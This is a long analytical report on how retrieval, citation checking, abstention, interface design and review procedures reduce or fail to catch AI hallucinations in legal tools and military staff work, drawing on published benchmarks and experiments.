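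The system then gives the model only part of what it has found. If the selected passage contains the 40-tonne limit for wheeled vehicles but stops before the 30-tonne limit for tracked ones, the model can answer correctly only by luck. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The leading models of the time did well with sufficient passages but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when passages were insufficient.

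Even when a model retrieves the right passage, it can misread it. One legal tool wrote that a court had found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was. An equivalent mistake in intelligence would be to report a prisoner's claim as the interrogator's conclusion.

Finally, the answer may cite a real source that does not support it, which Magesh and colleagues call misgrounding. For example, the system might cite the genuine bridge survey for a limit of 60 tonnes that the survey does not support. An analyst who checks only that the link works and the survey covers the right bridge would miss the error. The researchers thought such errors potentially more dangerous than invented legal cases because they are harder to spot.

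Some stages fail much more often than others. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems in which several models pass material to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single web pages contained a mistake, compared with 62% of the sentences in summaries that combined all the pages from a search. Many of the mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. A model checked for the mistakes, and it agreed exactly with human judges on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model is much safer summarising one regulation than merging ten field reports.

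Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. They told the model that writes the final report not to use uncited information, and they gave it original extracts instead of another model's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points.

### Legal tools that promised not to hallucinate

Suppliers made strong claims about grounding well before the Pentagon did. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Its main rival, LexisNexis, advertised "hallucination-free" links to legal sources.

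That spring Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three of the companies' tools on about 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not select the ones the tools answered badly, and people with legal expertise marked the answers by hand. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

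Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval reduced errors but left many. LexisNexis's slogan could still be true in a narrow sense, because its links did lead to real documents. The researchers pointed out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant.

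A low hallucination rate per question can also be misleading if the tool often fails to give a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either declining or leaving out its sources, and nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations. Westlaw's tool gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it made more claims that could be wrong.

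These tools are now old, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, so the percentages do not apply to current products. But the gap between what the suppliers promised and what outsiders measured is a good reason to ask the Pentagon for its own measurements.

### Does Google Search "dramatically" reduce hallucination?

When GenAI.mil opened, CDAO said retrieval and Google Search dramatically reduced the risk of hallucination. The most useful independent evidence is from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which compares the same models with and without web search. *HalluHard* asked difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions. It required citations except in programming, where it checked whether the software components in an answer existed. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations.

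| Model and test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average of all subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, average of all subjects | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, law only | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude, research papers: wrong or invented source | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude, research papers: content the source does not support | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, research papers: wrong or invented source | 28.1% | 6.4% |
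| GPT-5.2, research papers: content the source does not support | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search cut wrong or invented sources by roughly four-fifths for both models. It did much less to make the content match the source, especially for GPT-5.2, and it did not help that model with law at all. The questions were deliberately obscure, so ordinary office questions should produce fewer errors.

Fan and colleagues have no result for Gemini with search because their marking software could not open the links it returned. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, does report one, although every model used the Brave search engine so that all had the same tool. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and declined 4.4%, which leaves about 12% wrong. Another of the tests, which requires long answers that stay within a supplied document, is closer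 to the work of someone who uploads a regulation and asks for a summary. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% on it, below the 74% of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The nearest public equivalent of the Pentagon's combination is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above ordinary search results. Oumi, a start-up that builds software for detecting hallucinations, tested them at the request of the New York Times. The share of summaries that gave the right answer rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to about 91% with Gemini 3, but only 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both right and fully supported by the sources they cited. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56% between the two versions.

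Google replied that the study had "serious holes", objecting that its questions were unlike those of real users and that some of its reference answers were wrong. Another weakness is that Oumi compared each summary only with the fragments of text its links pointed to, while Gemini may have read more of the page. Some of the claims Oumi called unsupported may therefore have had support. Oumi also sells a remedy for the problem it measured. Even if the 39% is inexact, the study illustrates that a correct answer is not always well supported.

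Letting a model do more research can make its citations less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, examined cited reports from 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's links worked 94% of the time and usually led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 48.5% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An officer who tells a model to search more widely may therefore get a less reliable report that looks better researched.

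Their method was strict, because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the writer never meant it to support. They also used a model to do the marking. Other tests have produced more favorable results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search.

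The Pentagon's claim is therefore fair about invented sources, and plausible about short factual questions that can be answered from public web pages. It is too strong as a general statement about drafts and research reports.

### Declining to answer

A developer can also set an abstention threshold, so that the system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 60 with high confidence (2 wrong), 25 with medium confidence (4 wrong) and 15 with low confidence (8 wrong).

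| The system answers when confidence is | Answers given | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 100 | 14 | 0 |
| High or medium | 85 | 6 | 7 |
| High | 60 | 2 | 28 |

Withholding the low-confidence answers is worthwhile, since it removes 8 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Withholding the medium-confidence answers as well removes only 4 more wrong answers, along with 21 right ones. That might be acceptable when deciding whether to send a tank over a bridge, but it would be a nuisance when drafting a job description. The benefit also depends on how good the confidence scores are. If they were no better than chance, a higher threshold would remove the same share of right and wrong answers.

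Real models show a similar trade-off. In Cheng and colleagues' test of answers from memory, OpenAI's o3 declined 2% of questions and GPT-5 declined 13%. GPT-5 gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, and only about one fewer right answer. GPT-5 mini declined 68%, and half of the answers it did give were wrong. These are different models, so the comparison reflects more than a change in the threshold for answering.

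In a grounded system, the developer can also have a model check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before answering. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly in 93% of 115 test cases. Abstaining whenever the passages fall short would lose some correct answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory. The researchers therefore used both the sufficiency judgement and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the proportion of answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, a useful but modest gain.

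Models may be least likely to abstain when asked about things that are real but obscure. Fan and colleagues found that models more readily declined questions about works of art and papers that did not exist than about little-known real ones. They suggest that the training text contains just enough about obscure subjects to encourage a guess. If so, asking a model about a minor bridge that a few web pages mention could be riskier than asking about one that nobody has written about.

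### Asking again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. In repeated sampling, software asks the same question several times and flags the answer if the replies disagree. The two-answer check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment was a simple version of this method.

Comparing repeated replies to the same question works best when there are many possible wrong answers. A model that guesses a date or a load limit at random will rarely pick the same one twice. But if the question is whether a bridge will hold and the model guesses yes or no with equal probability, two replies will agree half the time, and five will all agree one time in 16. Repetition also fails to catch errors that recur in every reply. If the software gives the model the same truncated passage each time, the model may well repeat the same wrong limit, so the software should repeat the search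 too.

Different models share many of their mistakes, so asking several of them, as GenAI.mil users now can, can still miss errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

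*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match in pattern. For human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

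### A second model that checks each claim

A more promising use of a second model is to compare the draft with the sources. The software splits the draft into separate claims, finds the passages that should support each one, and uses the second model to check whether they do. The software then deletes the unsupported claims or marks them for a person to review.

Suppose a draft collection contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A checker with a catch rate of 80% finds 40 of them and leaves 10, or 1%. Now suppose that half of the errors are ones that both models share and the checker never catches. Those 25 all survive. The checker finds 80% of the other 25 and leaves 5, so 30 errors remain, or 3%:

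errors left = 5% × [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8)] = 3%

The checker's real catch rate is then 40%, half of what a test on unshared errors would have suggested. It will also flag some correct claims. If it flags 5% of the 950 correct ones, the reviewer will see about 48 false alarms along with the 20 errors it catches. A reviewer would still much rather check these 68 claims than all 1,000.

The figure of one half is an assumption. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it accepted the wrong answers it would have given itself. But that judge could compare answers only with its own. A checker has the source, which should make it better at catching misread numbers. In Fan and colleagues' sample of about 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with people on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, fairly close to the 92.5% agreement between two people.

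Two models are more likely to fail together on unsupported inferences. In the ship episode, a checker that opened the manifest might have caught a misread entry. But if the chatbot had read the manifest correctly and drawn an unsupported conclusion about the cargo's purpose, a second model with the same associations might have found the item listed and accepted the claim. The checker would also miss errors in the source itself.

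### Primer's near-zero rate

Primer, which sells AI to the US government, markets a claim checker of this kind as retrieval-augmented generation verification. According to Air Force Times, the company announced a hallucination rate of 0.3%, compared with 10% for many other platforms, and said the system caught more than 99% of errors before they reached users. A sponsored post in Breaking Defense, *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less*, gives the rate as 0.1%, compared with 5% to 10% for leading models.

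These are a vendor's claims. Neither account describes the test documents, the number of answers or who marked them, or mentions anyone outside the company repeating the test. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If 10% of the original output were wrong and the checker caught 99% of those errors, 0.1% of the output would still be wrong. For 0.3% to remain, the original error rate would have to be at least 30%, or the figures would have to come from different tests.

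If the 0.3% is the error rate for single claims rather than whole answers, and the errors are independent, about 6% of reports with 20 claims will contain at least one error. That would still be an excellent result, but a commander who reads one such report a day would see an error every two or three weeks on average.

The method is sensible, and Primer may well have a good product. Its chief executive, Sean Moriarty, conceded that the underlying data can be flawed and that room for error remains. A buyer could find out how well the system works by planting known errors in the buyer's own documents, running the system on them, and counting both the errors it misses and the correct claims it rejects.

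### Secret networks and conflicting reports

Live Google Search does not help on a secret network, which has no open connection to the public internet. The other methods can work there if the network holds the models and documents. Primer's staff say its platform can run on suitcase-sized equipment aboard a surveillance aircraft. Repeated sampling may be less practical on such equipment, since asking a question five times takes about five times the computing.

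If access rules bar the search software from opening a restricted intercept, the model will answer without it, and the analyst may not know that anything is missing. A checker needs the same access as the model, or it will flag every claim that rests on a document it cannot open. It is hard to tell from published tests how often either problem would occur, because most use public web pages. Onweller and colleagues say they did not test private document collections.

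Retrieval tools have trouble with conflicting sources even where clear rules rank them. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools made errors about the hierarchy of courts. Westlaw's tool generated a statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. Intelligence has no such fixed hierarchy, since a newer report is not always better than an older one and a source with excellent access may be lying.

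When sources conflict, abstaining is safe but not very helpful. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory passages can count as insufficient, so a system that followed it might decline to answer a question about a bridge whose surveys disagree, even though the analyst needs to know that they disagree. Repeated sampling might reveal the disagreement if different runs happened to retrieve different surveys, but a majority vote would hide it and could favour whichever number more people had copied.

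Claim-by-claim checking has a similar weakness. A checker that opens only the cited survey will find the stated limit there and pass the claim, even if another report contradicts it. To catch such conflicts, it would also have to search for documents that contradict the draft and show them to the analyst alongside the cited source.

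## Do interface design and staff procedures help people catch errors?

Even with automatic checks, a person has to judge the claims that software flags and find the errors it misses. Screen design and office procedures can both affect how carefully that person looks. Researchers have run many experiments on screen design, mostly with members of the public, but there is far less evidence about office procedures.

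### Answering before seeing the model's answer

If an analyst reads a manifest and writes down what the cargo is before opening a chatbot's answer, they have something to compare the answer with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

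| Identifying the ingredient to replace | Suggestion at once | Slower designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The slower designs clearly reduced over-reliance on this part of the task. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

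Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, so people using the slower designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions works out as

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

The same calculation gives 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The slower designs therefore seem to have reduced some over-reliance but increased under-reliance, which is worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

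Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment supports making people pause more than it supports any particular way of doing it. Participants also found the slower designs more complex, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred might pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

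In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o. On difficult questions from the American law school admission test, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the advice, which was wrong half the time. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or GPT-4o had given it. Answering first let them compare two answers, but they still had to judge which was right.

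The researchers also tried three changes to the advice. Reminding people to verify it helped them decide when to follow it on the law school questions, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting doubtful words reduced over-reliance on the advice for the law school questions, but people also tended to follow good advice less. Leaving out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning, made them more self-reliant, but they took significantly longer.

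Warnings have a poor record, and the reminder is a modest exception. However, each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A system's answers can also include wording that signals uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some of them, half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

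Participants who saw AI answers with first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

The hedges did more to help people reject the system's wrong answers than to make them reject its right ones. When the system was wrong, people were right 52.0% of the time with a first-person hedge and 43.6% without one. When the system was right, the same hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. The impersonal hedge made people reject right answers more often than the first-person one did, lowering their accuracy on those answers from 94.8% to 83.1%.

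Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better, but the system would need to detect which of its answers are doubtful.

Hedging in the first person also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. GenAI.mil offers several models, so staff who dislike one that hedges could switch to one that sounds more certain.

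Participants without the AI did best, answering 74.2% of questions correctly and taking about a minute and a half per question instead of two. Even with a warning label, using an unreliable AI was worse than using none. This does not mean that staff should give up AI, since few people would keep using a system that was wrong half the time.

### Highlighted words and confidence labels

More detailed displays of uncertainty have not worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The display showed the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, for each word, or not at all.

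| Where the display showed uncertainty | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed how long they took. Highlighting words made them agree with the model more often overall. This may be partly because the method marks words to which the model gave a low probability, rather than facts that are likely to be wrong. If the model gave "bear" and "carry" similar probabilities, the display could highlight a harmless verb and leave an invented limit of 60 tonnes unmarked.

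The display for each step reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and web searches fell too. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt able to judge reliability from the display. Relying on the display would be efficient if it were accurate, but models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

Labels can also influence people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63 on average, although one wrong answer recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence label, the average rating was 3.77 with a high-confidence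 label and 3.62 with a low-confidence one, about the same difference as between right and wrong answers.

In interviews for the same research, people disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. The main experiment recorded ratings rather than actions, so it can't show how many people would have taken the wrong dose.

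Results were more encouraging for physicians, who scored 7.6 points higher when they saw reliability cues beside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. They had the medical knowledge to act on a cue, which most participants in the other experiments lacked. An armed force could reasonably try such cues with specialists but should not assume that they will help clerks.

### Links that people do not open

A linked source is useful only if the reader opens it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had relied on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of the link agreed with it. Readers who do this would miss a kind of error that remains common in grounded systems, in which a real source is cited for a claim it does not support.

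Software could display the relevant passage beside the claim so that users can read it without clicking. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the page. For the bridge survey, the display should include the whole table of limits, not just the line for wheeled vehicles.

### Labels and certificates

The interface affects the person using the model, but people who later receive a report never see it. To inform these readers, DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, proposed rules in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (2024), published in an Air University journal. Any document written with generative AI would have to disclose this prominently, certify that a human has verified the generated text, and cite the tool wherever its text appears. Authors would have to leave out any generated statement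 for which they could not find an outside source.

The citation for each passage is the most useful part because it shows a reviewer where to look. A notice on the front page would become less informative as AI use spread. One Pentagon official described an office where every product must go through AI at least once, and every report from such an office would carry the same notice.

The certificate is a weaker safeguard because a signature makes someone responsible without showing which documents that person opened. DeLaCerda took the idea from federal judges in Texas and Pennsylvania who require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-assisted filings. A certificate that named the document and line checked for each important claim would be harder to sign without looking, and a supervisor could spot-check a few entries.

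The proposal also has an exemption that could let serious errors through. An author need not disclose a tool that only leads to a separate verifiable source or prompts an independent human decision. This is sensible for search engines and spelling checkers. But an analyst who asks a chatbot what a cargo is, finds the answer convincing and writes it up in their own words could sincerely regard this as an independent decision, and the reader would then see no label on the most important sentence.

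DeLaCerda claims that the framework would sufficiently reduce the harm from hallucinations, but the article reports no trial. Researchers could run one by giving two groups of reviewers the same reports, one group with the citations and the other without, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

To trace an error, an office also needs a record of the question, the model and its version, the full answer and the documents the model used. The record should stay attached when someone copies a claim from the answer into another report. Without it, a reviewer who finds a suspicious sentence has to work out where it came from, as the inspectors of West Midlands Police did.

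### What ICD 203 and ICD 206 already require

American intelligence agencies already have some of these rules. Two Intelligence Community Directives from the Director of National Intelligence set standards for finished analysis long before GenAI.mil existed.

ICD 203, which covers the quality of analysis, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. It also sets probability ranges for certain terms, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 95% to 99% for "almost certain". Analysts may not put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

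ICD 206, which covers sourcing, requires the analytic products an agency distributes to cite the reporting their judgements depend on, usually in endnotes, so that a reader with access can find it. They must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as whether an informant had direct knowledge. Where useful, they include a summary assessment of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

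An analyst who followed the substance of both directives would have had to find the intelligence behind a claim about nuclear components and separate it from the chatbot's inference. It is not public whether the directives covered the report on the Chinese ship, or whether it had endnotes. Officials told CNN that no single standard governed how staff verify AI output. This can be true even when a report must meet ICD 203, because the directive sets standards for the analysis, not for each tool used to produce it.

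An analyst can use AI a second time to produce a report in the required format without doing the work the format is supposed to represent. Suppose the analyst's notes read: "Chatbot thinks item 14 could be centrifuge tubing. Product code not checked." The analyst asks a model to turn them into a standard report. The model writes that the ship is "likely" carrying centrifuge components, cites the manifest and an intercept, and describes both as reliable.

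The report now includes a probability term, endnotes and source descriptions, but nobody estimated the 55% to 80% chance that the term implies. The manifest and the intercept are real, but neither mentions a centrifuge. The endnotes omit both the warning about the product code and the chatbot, which was the actual source of the claim.

A supervisor who only checked that every required part was present would approve this report, but one who asked which line in the manifest supports the judgement would find the problem. Agencies could also require analysts to write the judgement, the probability and the caveats themselves before a model edits the text, and to send their notes to the reviewer with the finished version. This would preserve the doubt about the product code if the analyst had written it down, but it would not help if the analyst had no doubts.

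### Reviewers who read the evidence first

Review is more useful when the reviewer sees the raw evidence, and probably even more useful when they see it before the draft. For example, a second analyst would read the manifest and write down their findings before opening the report. This applies the idea of answering first to the reviewer instead of the user.

When the AI in the meal experiment was wrong, people who never saw its suggestion did much better than those using the slower designs. But on the questions where the AI was right, the figures imply that the unaided group answered only about 40% correctly, so reviewers like these would dispute most of the AI's correct answers. The method therefore needs reviewers who know the subject, and offices should reserve it for claims that justify a specialist's time.

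Before anyone uses force, a commander should want independent confirmation, such as the loading port's records or a new satellite image, not just a second reading of the same papers.

The best time to require the original evidence and an independent source is when planners decide whether to act. Unlike the analyst, they know how they intend to use the answer, so they can wait until someone shows them both. The check in the ship episode came at about this point, but a fixed rule would have moved it to the start of planning, before aircraft were in the air.

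### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The planted errors suggested for training can also test a headquarters' procedures, if someone tracks each error through every step from the analyst to the commander. This drill tests whether reviewers, as well as users, catch the errors, and shows where errors get through.

If a reviewer finds 28 of the 40 errors planted in a drill, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin would be about 6 points.

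The same drill can estimate how many genuine errors remain. If the reviewer also finds 14 mistakes that nobody planted, and these were as hard to find as the planted ones, the documents originally held about 14 / 0.7 = 20 genuine errors, so about 6 remain. Software testers have used this method for decades. Its weakness is the assumption that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find. Made-up citations are easy to plant and catch, so a drill that used only those would overestimate the reviewers' skill and underestimate the number of errors left in the documents.

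### Calmer models are not more truthful models

Some procedures change how staff instruct the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested two simple changes in a wargame where a small open model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for peaceful steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

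The first change was to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. The second was to instruct the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, which cut the score by 57%. Users can make either change without technical training if the product allows it. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less than they had without the changes.

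Like Drinkall's simulated crises, the experiment did not measure factual error. Elbaum and Panter mention that asking a model to reflect can reduce hallucinations, but they did not test this.

Lowering the temperature could make some hallucinations harder to notice. Near zero, a model tends to repeat an invented figure, such as a load limit, when the user asks again, and the user may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

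The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because they tested one model and ran each version ten times. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a commander needs advice that is sound as well as restrained. The study does show that the wording of an instruction can change a model's advice a great deal, which is a good reason to record the instruction with the answer.

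### Do the checks cancel the speed?

All these procedures take time, and armed forces adopted generative AI largely to save time. Some of the resistance to them is therefore reasonable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. In war, delaying a correct warning can also cost lives.

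Most staff work, though, leaves time for checking. The agent for spot reports cut the time to produce one from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Comparing the report with its sources for three minutes would bring the total to four and a half minutes, still less than a quarter of the original time.

Offices can also check outputs more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Suppose a headquarters uses AI to produce 1,000 outputs and saves an average of 15 minutes on each, or 250 hours in all.

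| Use of the output | Outputs | Check for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine drafting | 900 | 1 minute | 15 hours |
| Advice that affects money or operations | 90 | 10 minutes | 15 hours |
| Support for a decision to use force | 10 | 2 hours | 20 hours |

These checks take 50 hours, a fifth of the time the AI saved. Giving every output the two-hour check would take 2,000 hours, eight times what the AI saved. The numbers are invented, but the result holds wherever dangerous uses are a small share of the total.

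The weakness is that somebody has to sort the outputs correctly, and re-sort them when their use changes. This is another reason to make independent confirmation a requirement of the decision to act.

The objection about speed is strongest when a target will disappear within seconds. No reviewer can open an intercept in that time, so the force must either test the system thoroughly beforehand and accept its measured error rate, or keep the model out of that decision. Commanders have much longer to decide about a cargo ship, and checking the manifest again would probably have taken less time than getting the boarding party ready.
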